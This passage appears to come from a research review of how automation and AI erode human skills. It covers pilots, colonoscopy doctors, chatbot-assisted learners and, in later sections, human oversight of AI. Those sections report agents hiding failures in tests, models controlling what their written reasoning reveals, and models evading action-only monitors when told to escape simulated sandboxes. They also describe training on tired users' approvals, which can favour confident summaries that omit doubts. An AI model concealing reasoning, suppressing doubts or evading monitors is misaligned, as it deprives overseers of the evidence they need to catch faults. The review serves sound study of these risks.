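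Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the dissertation behind that review, gives the figures for a worked example. Suppose a technician practises an emergency shutdown for 50 days and her accuracy improves by 1.49 SD, the average gain from training. The average loss is 0.25 SD almost at once and a further 0.08 SD each month. After a year without practice, she has kept

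1.49 − 0.25 − (12 × 0.08) = 0.28 SD

or about a fifth of what she gained. Getting it back should be quicker than learning it was. Tatel describes an early experimenter, Swift, who practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. If the technician needs the same proportion of her original training, she will also be back to standard after 11 days. One man at a typewriter is a very rough guide, but Tatel reports that people in several such early studies relearned faster than they had first learned.

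The estimate for a full year is also uncertain. Nearly half the gaps in the main analysis lasted a week or less, so the figures for longer gaps rely on far fewer results and on the assumption that people lose the same amount every month.

Skills that people rarely get to use are especially likely to fade. Tatel cites a study in which only 5 percent of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in those skills. Even occasional practice slowed the loss of accuracy. People lost skill at simple laboratory tasks faster than at complex or realistic ones, perhaps because they put more effort into learning the harder tasks.

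Less is known about purely mental work. Tatel describes older reviews in which people remembered physical procedures better than facts. But the new analysis left out tasks with no physical component, so it doesn't show how quickly a lawyer forgets how to check a contract or an engineer forgets how to check a calculation.

Wisher, Kern and colleagues (1994), in *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve*, studied relearning on a larger scale. The US Army gave five days of retraining to 126 volunteers who had left active duty between seven months and more than ten years earlier. Of the combat engineers who had served a full tour, 75 percent reached the required standard on a test of job knowledge, compared with 53 percent of those who had only had basic training for the job. Aptitude made an even bigger difference, with 93 percent of soldiers who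 had scored in the upper half on the Army's entrance test passing, compared with 47 percent of the rest.

The length of the soldiers' time away had no consistent effect on their scores before retraining or on how much they improved. This seems to conflict with a steady monthly loss of skill, but all of them had been away for at least seven months. Wisher and colleagues note that people forget most kinds of skill fastest at first, so the soldiers may already have lost most of what they were going to lose. Instructors also tested practical tasks immediately after teaching them, so some soldiers may have been copying what they had just seen.

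### Losing a skill and never learning it

The typist and the soldiers had all learned their skills once. Trained adults who stopped work under broad automation could probably recover many of their skills in weeks or months, if they had a reason to and someone to teach them. People who had never trained would have to learn from scratch. In the example above, that means 50 days instead of 11. For a surgeon, it might mean more than ten years of education instead of a few months of supervised practice.

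Retraining also needs instructors who are up to date. The Army had plenty because the rest of its personnel had kept working. If a country trained no new engineers for forty years, it would run out of people to teach engineering as well as people to practise it, which is why Russell worries about the young.

### Whether young people would study less

Students respond to the job market when they choose what to study. A Federal Reserve note (2025) cites several studies in which changes in local or state demand for an occupation affected two-year college programmes for that occupation.

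AI may already be having a similar effect. In an October 2025 survey, Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, 42 percent of American bachelor's students said AI had made them think at least a fair amount about changing their main subject, as did 56 percent of students on shorter associate degrees. GZERO Media (2026), citing Gallup's polling, reports that 16 percent of students had already changed their programme because of AI.

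It is less clear whether students are moving away from AI-threatened subjects in general. Lichtenberg (2026), in *College students are voting with their feet on AI*, reports that Goldman Sachs sees such a shift. The Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, found no sign that students were avoiding degrees exposed to AI. It suggests that students may not yet know which subjects will lose value, and that colleges may change what they teach. Some students who switched may also have moved from one exposed subject to another.

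None of these findings measures how hard students work or how much they learn. A student who gives up programming for nursing is still learning a skill. In *Adapting to AI*, Chuan et al. (2026) plan to tell some undergraduates at a large state university how AI has changed various occupations, and then track their courses, degrees and later jobs. The experiment could show whether bad news about jobs makes students less likely to graduate. Adding exam marks and hours of study would show whether those who stay enrolled make less effort.

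If skills earn less, young people have less reason to learn them, but if jobs are also scarce, they give up less pay by staying in education. In recessions the second effect is often stronger, so young people get more schooling. But most of them, like the American farm children and the Cherokee families' children, can expect to need a job one day. Under broad automation, they would give up no wage by studying and could expect none later, so they would need another reason to study, such as curiosity, pressure from their parents or the respect of their friends. Nobody has yet been able to observe whether those reasons are strong enough to get someone through ten years of medical training.

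## Skills of people who leave tasks to machines

A pilot who switches on the autopilot stops practising certain tasks but, unlike someone who loses a job, keeps their pay, status and daily routine. Automation at work therefore provides the clearest evidence available on the effects of lack of practice alone.

### The ironies of automation

Engineers tend to automate whatever they know how to automate and leave people the rest. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how operators in industrial plants and cockpits therefore spend most of their time watching a machine that works, and have to take over when it fails. Taking over is the hardest part of the job, and operators no longer get the routine practice that used to prepare them for it.

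Bainbridge argued that an expert operator who has spent a long time only watching an automated plant may have become a beginner again. An experienced operator can raise the plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. When the output swings, an operator who has lost this skill can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his own correction.

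Operators also forget what they know about the plant, because people recall most easily what they use often. Classroom lessons are a poor substitute, since operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. An operator who responds to an alarm also has to act without preparation, whereas manual operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

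Watching a machine is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Managers can make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The first people to supervise automated plants had previously run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were relying on skills from that experience, which later operators would never acquire. This is Russell's fear on the scale of one workplace. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator, though a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

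### What airline pilots forget

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with parts of the automation turned off. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours.

The pilots' physical skills held up well. Only two of the 16 ever practised flying with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer, turned off. Yet when the pilots flew an arrival that way, they strayed from the assigned course only once in 48 opportunities. They missed the assigned speed 7 times in 48, compared with 4 times on autopilot.

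The pilots had much more trouble when they had to navigate by radio beacon, which none of them had practised recently, instead of using the flight computer.

| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a significant error, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tune in the radio beacon | 1 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Identify the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
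| Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 |

Nearly all the pilots remembered how to work the equipment, but they made mistakes keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

Casner and colleagues also introduced faults and turned off the system that warns of them. When an altimeter gave false readings, every pilot said something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 still followed it away from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots slowed down until they set off the warning that the aircraft was about to stall. Half the pilots set off that warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

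These results show which skills were weak, but not that the pilots had once been better, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores and no comparison group of pilots who flew by hand. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. On a real flight, a second pilot might also have pointed out the mistakes, but the copilot in the simulator was told not to.

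In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' physical skills had barely faded, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations.

Casner and colleagues believe pilots can keep their thinking skills by closely following what the automation does. About every two minutes, they asked pilots what they were thinking about, and those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors. Wandering thoughts accounted for about 30 percent of the differences between pilots. But some pilots may be less attentive than others, whatever equipment they use.

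Regulators drew on the early research when they decided how long a pilot may go without flying. The limit is almost two years for flying by sight without passengers, but only six months for flying on instruments, which demands more thought. Because these rules count time away from flying, the 747 pilots, who had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, would never come near the limit, however little they flew by hand. Many airlines let pilots turn off the automation occasionally to practise, but 5 of the 16 said they spent no time flying with even just the autopilot off.

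### Polish doctors and colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software to mark suspicious growths on the screen. After the software was introduced, doctors did some colonoscopies with it and some without it, depending on the date.

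In the three months before the AI software arrived, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopy patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without AI (145 of 648). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

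The doctors may have paid less attention rather than lost skill. Losing a fifth of their ability in three months seems unlikely for people so experienced, especially since they still did 47 percent of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such support become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping. A lapse of attention can still harm patients, but doctors could probably correct it much faster than they could regain a lost skill, so the decline would not last.

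This was an observational study, so the fall may also have other causes. The later patients were younger, and adenomas are much less common in people under 60. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took.

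The details also give reason for caution. Among the 14 male doctors, the rate fell by only 2.9 percentage points, which could be chance. Among the five female doctors, it fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, but an unusually high rate tends to fall back towards the average anyway. Doctors found about 6 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. In a reply to letters from van de Sande and other doctors, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as "hypothesis-generating".

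The main challenge comes from Japan. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one hospital for three years after it had put AI in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half of them without AI. In those, doctors with high detection rates at the start did better over time, and doctors with low rates showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that developers of the software were on the research team. (It also says the Polish fall was largest among less experienced doctors, though the Polish study included only experienced ones.)

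Three years tests lasting decline much better than three months, so the Japanese result makes it less likely that the Polish doctors permanently lost skill. Neither study included beginners, and neither randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for long enough to compare their unaided skill.

Patients may be better off even if doctors lose some skill. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at hospitals that received AI, and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at those that did not. The study measured doctors' performance with the software, so it can't show how they would do without it.

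### Learning with AI

Experienced pilots and doctors learned their skills before the machines were introduced. Experiments with learners are more relevant to Russell's fear, because they test whether people acquire a skill at all when a machine can do the work.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in which high-school pupils in Turkey practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints written by teachers instead of solutions, or, in the control group, without AI. Park and colleagues report that after four 90-minute sessions, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the control group on an exam without AI. Park and colleagues say the hints prevented this harm entirely, but Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, say the hints prevented only part of it.

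Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with American adults. Participants solved problems with or without a chatbot that already had the solutions, and the researchers removed the chatbot without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 percent of the final fraction problems, compared with 74 percent for the control group. But the researchers had excluded anyone who got fewer than three of the earlier problems right, and people with AI could reach three by copying the chatbot's answers. This rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the control group lost many more of its weakest members.

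The second experiment removed this bias by testing everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. People who had used AI were also a little more likely to skip a problem, but that difference could be due to chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group skipped 8 percent of the final questions and the control group skipped 1 percent. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so participants in both groups had little reason to persist.

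In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everybody then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, with the largest gap in finding errors in code (InfoQ, 2026). The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant, and this difference could be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members ran into errors and had to fix them.

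In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were free to use AI did better than the others on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and about three-quarters of the gain remained a week later.

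| Test without AI | After using AI | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, second experiment (Liu and colleagues) | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension (Liu and colleagues) | 76% | 89% |
| New programming tools (Shen and Tamkin) | 50% | 67% |
| Facts and concepts (Contractor and Reyes) | 63% | 56% |

The results probably differ because the AI did different parts of the work. In the fraction experiments, most people used it to do what the test later required. The undergraduates mostly asked it to explain concepts. They spent 12 percent less time writing than the control group and 10 percent more time reading and searching for information, and the test was about what they had read. This doesn't explain everything, since their unaided essays a week later were also clearer and more relevant. The gain in test scores is also small, at 6.7 percentage points, or a third of one question on a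 five-question test.

None of these experiments shows that people lost a skill they already had. Ten minutes with a chatbot can't make an adult forget the fractions they learned at school. The control group had had more practice by the time of the test, and may have been more willing to try. Most of the experiments tested people immediately, so they can't show whether the gap would last. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates still did worse some time after AI-assisted coursework. Contractor and Reyes cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support staff learned from an AI assistant, so the effect at work can also be positive.

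### Ways of using AI that preserve skill

In all three sets of experiments from 2026, people who asked AI for explanations did better afterwards than people who asked it for answers. Liu and colleagues asked participants in their second experiment how they had used the chatbot.

| Use of AI | Number of people | Final problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
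| Not at all | 37 | 89% |
| Control group, no AI available | 277 | 77% |

People chose how to use the chatbot, so the results don't show that asking for hints is harmless and asking for answers is not. Those who ignored it had the same practice as the control group, yet the share of the final problems they solved was 12 points higher. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups' scores had not differed clearly in the first test. The same may be true of people who asked for hints.

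Shen and Tamkin identified six ways in which programmers used the assistant. Average quiz scores were between 65 and 86 percent for the three that involved more thinking, such as asking only about concepts or asking for explanations along with code, and between 24 and 39 percent for the other three. These differences are large, but the AI group had only 26 people, or about four per pattern. Like the programmers, the undergraduates chose how to use AI. Those who used it mainly for explanations kept their gains for a week, while those who used it to write produced better essays only while they had it.

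*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Those who struggled most may have been the most likely to ask for help, so the help itself may not explain the difference.

The Turkish trial is therefore still the best evidence that hints preserve learning, because the researchers decided which pupils got hints and which got answers. It also suggests that software design matters, since pupils can't copy a solution that the chatbot doesn't give them. But an adult with a deadline can usually get the solution from another chatbot.

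People who already have a skill can protect it by sometimes working without the machine. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, recommend scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI turned off, and recording doctors' performance with and without it separately. Nobody knows how much unaided practice is enough. In Park and colleagues' simulation, reserving 20 percent of tasks for people preserved much of their ability. But the Polish doctors worked without AI almost half the time and still found fewer adenomas. Either they had not lost skill, or regular practice protects people less than it did in the simulation.

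### What brain scans of essay writers show

*Cognitive Debt*, a review of this research, prominently features a study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025). Over four months, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, while researchers recorded their brain activity using EEG. Those who used ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions in the frequencies associated with concentration. They also felt less ownership of their essays and remembered less of what they had written.

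The brain recordings are good evidence that people put in less mental effort when a chatbot writes for them, and the poor recall suggests they learned little from the essay. The recordings don't show harm to the brain, because lower activity during a task doesn't mean that the brain has been weakened.

More worryingly, ChatGPT users' brain activity stayed low when they switched to writing alone. But they had spent the earlier sessions practising writing with ChatGPT, so they may have been less used to writing without help. The study was also small. If its three groups were equal, each had 18 people, so only a difference of about 0.65 SD or more would be statistically significant. To show that people had lost ability, researchers would need to test a much larger group before and after months of AI use, with essays marked by examiners who don't know who used AI.

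*Cognitive Debt* also cites a survey of 666 people in which those who handed more of their thinking to tools scored much lower on critical thinking (a correlation of −0.75). The review acknowledges that this may be because weaker thinkers rely more on AI.

### Obsolete skills and skills for checking the machine

Some skills are not worth keeping once technology replaces them. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that gunpowder ended the need for archers and the printing press the need for copyists, and few people would want either skill back. On this view, a doctor who gets worse at spotting growths that software spots better is also losing a skill that is no longer needed.

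The comparison with the bow and musket holds when a new tool removes the need for a skill altogether, but not when people still need the old skill to notice that the new tool is wrong. A musketeer never had to check his shot with a bow. Pilots would likewise lose nothing by forgetting how to tune a radio beacon if every airport turned its beacons off, but they remembered how to do that. They had trouble working out where they were and which instrument to believe, and a pilot needs both abilities to catch a flight computer's mistake.

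Shen and Tamkin make a similar distinction between programming skills. They expect remembering the exact form of a command to matter less as AI writes more code, so they left code writing out of their quiz. They tested whether people could read code, understand its design and find errors, because someone who checks a machine's code needs those skills. The AI group fell furthest behind the control group at finding errors.

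Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may use the time saved to examine more of the bowel lining or decide what to do about a growth. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or misleading. One such ability is finding sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also lead to cancer. The software in the American hospitals did not improve detection of these lesions, so doctors there still had to find them themselves. The Polish study's detection rate excluded these lesions, so it can't show whether doctors became worse at finding them.

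Beginners can also need skills that experts no longer use. Few adults need to multiply fractions by hand, but Liu and colleagues point out that children who can't do it will struggle with algebra. An editorial on the American colonoscopy study raises a similar worry about trainees, who could rely on the software without anyone noticing how little they can do until it is turned off. Choosing which skills to drop based on what today's experts use is therefore risky, because they may have needed the old skills to become experts.

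People do sometimes keep up skills that machines have made unnecessary. *Cognitive Debt* describes how human Go players responded to machines' new strategies by exploring long-neglected moves instead of just copying the machines. But people play Go for pleasure, which is rarely why anyone does a work task such as cross-checking altimeters.

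## Whether lost competence would weaken human oversight of AI

Three groups oversee AI, and they need different abilities. Specialists check the AI systems themselves, professionals supervise AI in their own field, and citizens decide what AI may do, mostly through the politicians they elect. Losing a particular skill could therefore severely weaken one group's oversight and leave another's almost unaffected.

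### What overseers have to be able to do

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues describe the specialists' work in *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The report draws partly on 25 expert interviews. Specialists audit a model for worrying behaviour before its release, monitor it in use and investigate incidents. They need to find faults in work that a machine produced, the skill in which Shen and Tamkin's programmers fell furthest behind after learning with AI.

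Some employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already worry about losing the deeper skills they need to write and criticise code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. These are impressions rather than test results, and someone who has stopped reading code may still be able to read it.

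*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight by professionals such as doctors and pilots into monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, people need the right information and must notice and correctly interpret the important signs in it. To intervene, they need the opportunity, ability and resources to stop the system or change its output. A hospital can supply better information and a stop button, but noticing and interpreting depend on the doctor. Noticing a problem isn't enough, though. All of the Boeing 747 pilots realised that something was wrong with the altimeter, and most followed it anyway.

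Citizens need to judge whose advice on AI to trust and to notice when a government or company is hiding a failure, but they don't need to read code or fly aircraft. The studies of turnout show whether people without work still vote, but not whether they can judge advice or notice hidden failures.

### How overseeing AI agents could weaken the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that overseeing AI agents makes people less able to oversee them. An agent carries out many steps towards a goal on its own, such as finding a bug, rewriting the code and running the tests. Its user is often also its overseer, and has to follow the plan, foresee side effects and approve the riskier actions. The agent produces text faster than anyone can read it and keeps asking for permission, so users start approving requests without paying attention,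 a problem known as approval fatigue. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they lose practice and lose track of what the agent is doing, which makes the next request harder to judge.

Mitchell and colleagues think the damage could then spread to the AI. Developers often train models on people's reactions, so a careless approval can count as a success. Suppose an agent can present a plan either with three honest doubts or as a confident summary. If tired users approve the plan 80 percent of the time when they see the doubts and 95 percent of the time when they see the summary, training on those approvals will favour the summary. Later users will see fewer doubts and have less reason to look closely, even though no developer intended this.

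The steps in this argument have very different support.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Users approve actions without reading them | Mainly interviews and users' own accounts |
| People who rely on AI lose skills or fail to gain them | Measurements, but mostly over short periods and of other tasks |
| People who only watch a machine struggle to take over | Research on older kinds of automation, applied to AI agents by analogy |
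| Careless approvals make later AI harder to oversee | Reasoning; Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" |
| Agents learn which faults people will miss | Agents have hidden failures in tests, but the rest is conjecture |

Some research supports part of the training loop. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. But to show the whole loop, researchers would have to train one model on approvals from tired overseers and another on approvals from rested overseers, then test whether people find the first model's faults harder to catch.

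The argument also combines fatigue, which may pass overnight, with forgetting how the system works. Either could lead an overseer to let a dangerous action through, but only forgetting is enfeeblement in the sense of a lasting loss.

Users may also have good reasons to check less. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people using AI agents adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Someone who skims an agent's plan for a birthday website is saving effort for something more important. But some participants did not notice at the time that they were checking less, and people who don't notice the change can't correct it.

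Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to follow as they happen. They are right that this is harder, but much of their evidence that people are not adapting comes from personal accounts and the small study of essay writers' brain activity. That is too little evidence to show how people will do after years of practice.

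### Whether a small corps of experts would be enough

A country could let most people's skills decline and still keep a few thousand excellent overseers of AI. Most people already can't fly an airliner or run a nuclear reactor. Society relies on a small number of people who can, and it tests their skills. Bodkin and colleagues cite the licensing exams for American nuclear operators and the certification standards for pilots.

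Such a corps needs new members. As an illustration, suppose 3 percent of a profession leaves each year and nobody joins. The share left after t years is 0.97 to the power t, so half remain after

ln(0.5) / ln(0.97) ≈ 23 years

About 74 percent of the profession remains after 10 years and 30 percent after 40. The decline is slow enough to notice, but training replacements also takes time. If a government waited until half the profession had gone, and recruits then needed ten years of training, 37 percent of the original profession would remain when the first recruits started work.

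Preventing this would take few people. A corps of 10,000 with the same departure rate needs 300 recruits a year. With only 150, it would gradually shrink towards 5,000. Even if most young people saw no reason to study, a country could probably find 300 who did, and could pay them well. So the corps is a strong answer to the version of Russell's fear in which nobody is left who knows how things work.

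Employers may not train those recruits unless they are required to. According to The Decoder's *Returns on intuition*, Anthropic now hires more very experienced people because AI has made their intuition more valuable. One company can do this safely because other employers trained its senior staff years ago. If every company did it, the shrinking profession in the example would be a realistic forecast. The loss would be easy to miss at first because the average experience of the remaining staff would rise.

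The comparison with nuclear plants has another weakness. An examiner can ask how a reactor will respond to a loss of coolant, because engineers understand the physics. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, researchers understand today's AI systems much less well. An auditor could know everything in the textbooks and still fail to recognise a new kind of fault, so passing an exam would be weaker evidence of competence than it is in the nuclear industry.

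A small corps would also be better suited to auditing a few leading models before release than to working in hospitals, courts and building sites, where somebody has to notice when the AI has misjudged a particular patient or wall. Citizens would still have to decide whether to trust the corps. Bodkin and colleagues note that the organisations able to check leading AI companies depend mainly on those companies' voluntary cooperation, which makes it harder for the organisations to report failures. If few people outside the corps understood its work, citizens might not realise that it had become too close to the companies.

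### How oversight can fail without any loss of skill

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. A highly skilled reviewer can still lack all four.

People who review software are already short of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are packages of code changes that colleagues normally review before the company accepts them. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the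 share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 percent.

The next table turns those rounded figures into counts, assuming that they share a starting point.

| For every 100 pull requests at the start | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

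People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each did at least as much of this more careful kind of review. Reviewers also wrote about 9 percent more comments on AI-written changes than on other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Even so, the amount of code that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. This suggests that reviewers had too much code to review, not that they had lost the ability or will to review it.

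Open-source projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin and colleagues studied AI-related software from 224 organisations and found that regular contributors' code output rose by a median of 183 percent between early 2024 and mid-2026. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their early-2024 rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent for the rest. Multiplying output by these rates suggests that total comments per contributor stayed level or rose slightly, but this estimate is approximate because it combines a median with an average over all changes.

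Quality did not visibly fall with less human review at the company that He and colleagues studied. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated AI review had spread from about 19 to 84 percent of pull requests, and may have caught what people missed. But these crude measures would not reveal a security hole that nobody had found yet or code that will be hard to change in five years. The evidence also comes from a single company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and an unusually strong push to use them.

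Overseers may also lack usable evidence. AISI tracks how easily a monitor can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. The monitor is often another AI model, which reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

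AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that leading models can solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when a tester asks them to. When AISI told models to break out of weak simulated sandboxes (closed-off environments meant to contain them), newer models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Other methods can't yet fully replace written reasoning as a source of evidence.

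These changes in the models would make oversight harder even if auditors lost none of their skill, because an expert can't check reasoning that the model never wrote down.

### How much of the problem lost skill explains

A simple model helps to compare these causes. Suppose a reviewer catches a fault only if somebody examines the work, the evidence is visible and the reviewer recognises the fault. The share of faults caught is then

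share examined × chance the evidence is visible × chance the reviewer recognises it

The example below bases the share examined on the fall in commented reviews at He and colleagues' company. It assumes that skill falls by a fifth, roughly the drop in the Polish doctors' detection rate, though that drop may not have reflected any loss of skill. The starting values of 80 percent are invented.

| Situation | Examined | Visible | Recognised | Faults caught |
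|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 39% | 80% | 80% | 25% |
| More work, same skill | 21% | 80% | 80% | 13% |
| Same work, less skill | 39% | 80% | 64% | 20% |
| More work and less skill | 21% | 80% | 64% | 11% |

The extra work alone accounts for a drop of 12 percentage points, and the loss of skill accounts for 5. If models also hid more of their reasoning, the middle factor would fall too, and lost skill would account for an even smaller share of the total drop. On present evidence, enfeeblement is probably the smaller part of the problem. To improve oversight next year, a government would do more good by limiting the amount of unreviewed AI work and preserving access to models' reasoning than by training every reviewer.

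The balance could change over several decades. Skilled reviewers work faster and know where to look, so a loss of skill would also reduce the share of work that people examine. Building monitors and noticing when they have stopped working also takes skill. Because the factors multiply, a generation that could recognise almost no faults would catch almost none, however much time and evidence it had.

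### What the "enrichment paradox" model adds

Park and colleagues try to predict when such a loss would happen. In their first equation, people's capability, H, grows through the tasks they still do and declines through those they delegate. Their second equation describes how the share of tasks they delegate, D, changes:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

K is the AI's capability. People delegate more when it exceeds their own, and γ sets how strongly they respond to the gap. The δ term represents social pressure, which grows as more people delegate. The name "enrichment paradox" comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey. In the model, better AI similarly destabilises human capability.

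Park and colleagues simulated 100 people and found a threshold around K = 0.85, beyond which average human capability fell steeply, from 0.59 at K = 0.85 to 0.16 at K = 0.90. To place real AI on this scale, they divided models' scores on knowledge, coding, medical and law tests by human experts' scores. The ratio was 0.86 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in 2025, so current systems would be well past the threshold. But a high score on a medical exam does not mean a doctor can delegate nearly all of her work. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model.

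Their simulation does not support their further claim that modest rules, such as doing 20 percent of tasks without AI, would preserve most human ability. At K = 0.90, capability settled at 0.16 without a rule and at 0.31 with the 20 percent rule. The second figure is 92 percent higher, but it is still less than a third of full capability and well below the starting level of about 0.8. Even a rule covering 40 percent of tasks raised capability only to 0.53.

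The equations don't favour any particular amount of practice either. If delegation stays fixed, capability settles where learning balances forgetting. Leaving out the small term for relearning from scratch, this gives

H = 1 − (β/α) × D/(1 − D)

where α is the rate of learning and β the rate of forgetting. When people do 20 percent of tasks themselves, D/(1 − D) is 4, so everything depends on how fast people forget compared with how fast they learn. Park and colleagues fitted the model to several sets of data, and those fits lead to completely different answers.

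| Data behind the fit | β/α | Capability with 20% practice |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots | 0.002 | 99% |
| Pupils using a chatbot | 0.047 | 81% |
| School maths scores in 15 countries | 0.31 | 4% |

The last figure includes the relearning term because the short formula would give a negative number. For the pilots and pupils, Park and colleagues set the learning rate to 1 instead of measuring it. For the 15 countries, they used internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, though many other things affect maths scores. Twenty percent could therefore be far too much practice or far too little.

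The pilots' figure is also based on a 38 percent loss of ability that is really a failure rate. Suppose pilots' scores are spread evenly between 70 and 80 on a test with a pass mark of 70, and everyone then loses 4 points. Forty percent now fail, although the average score has dropped by only about 5 percent. If the pilots in the data had lost 5 percent of their ability instead of 38, the fitted forgetting rate would be about nine times lower. With a different pass mark, the failure rate could instead understate the loss.

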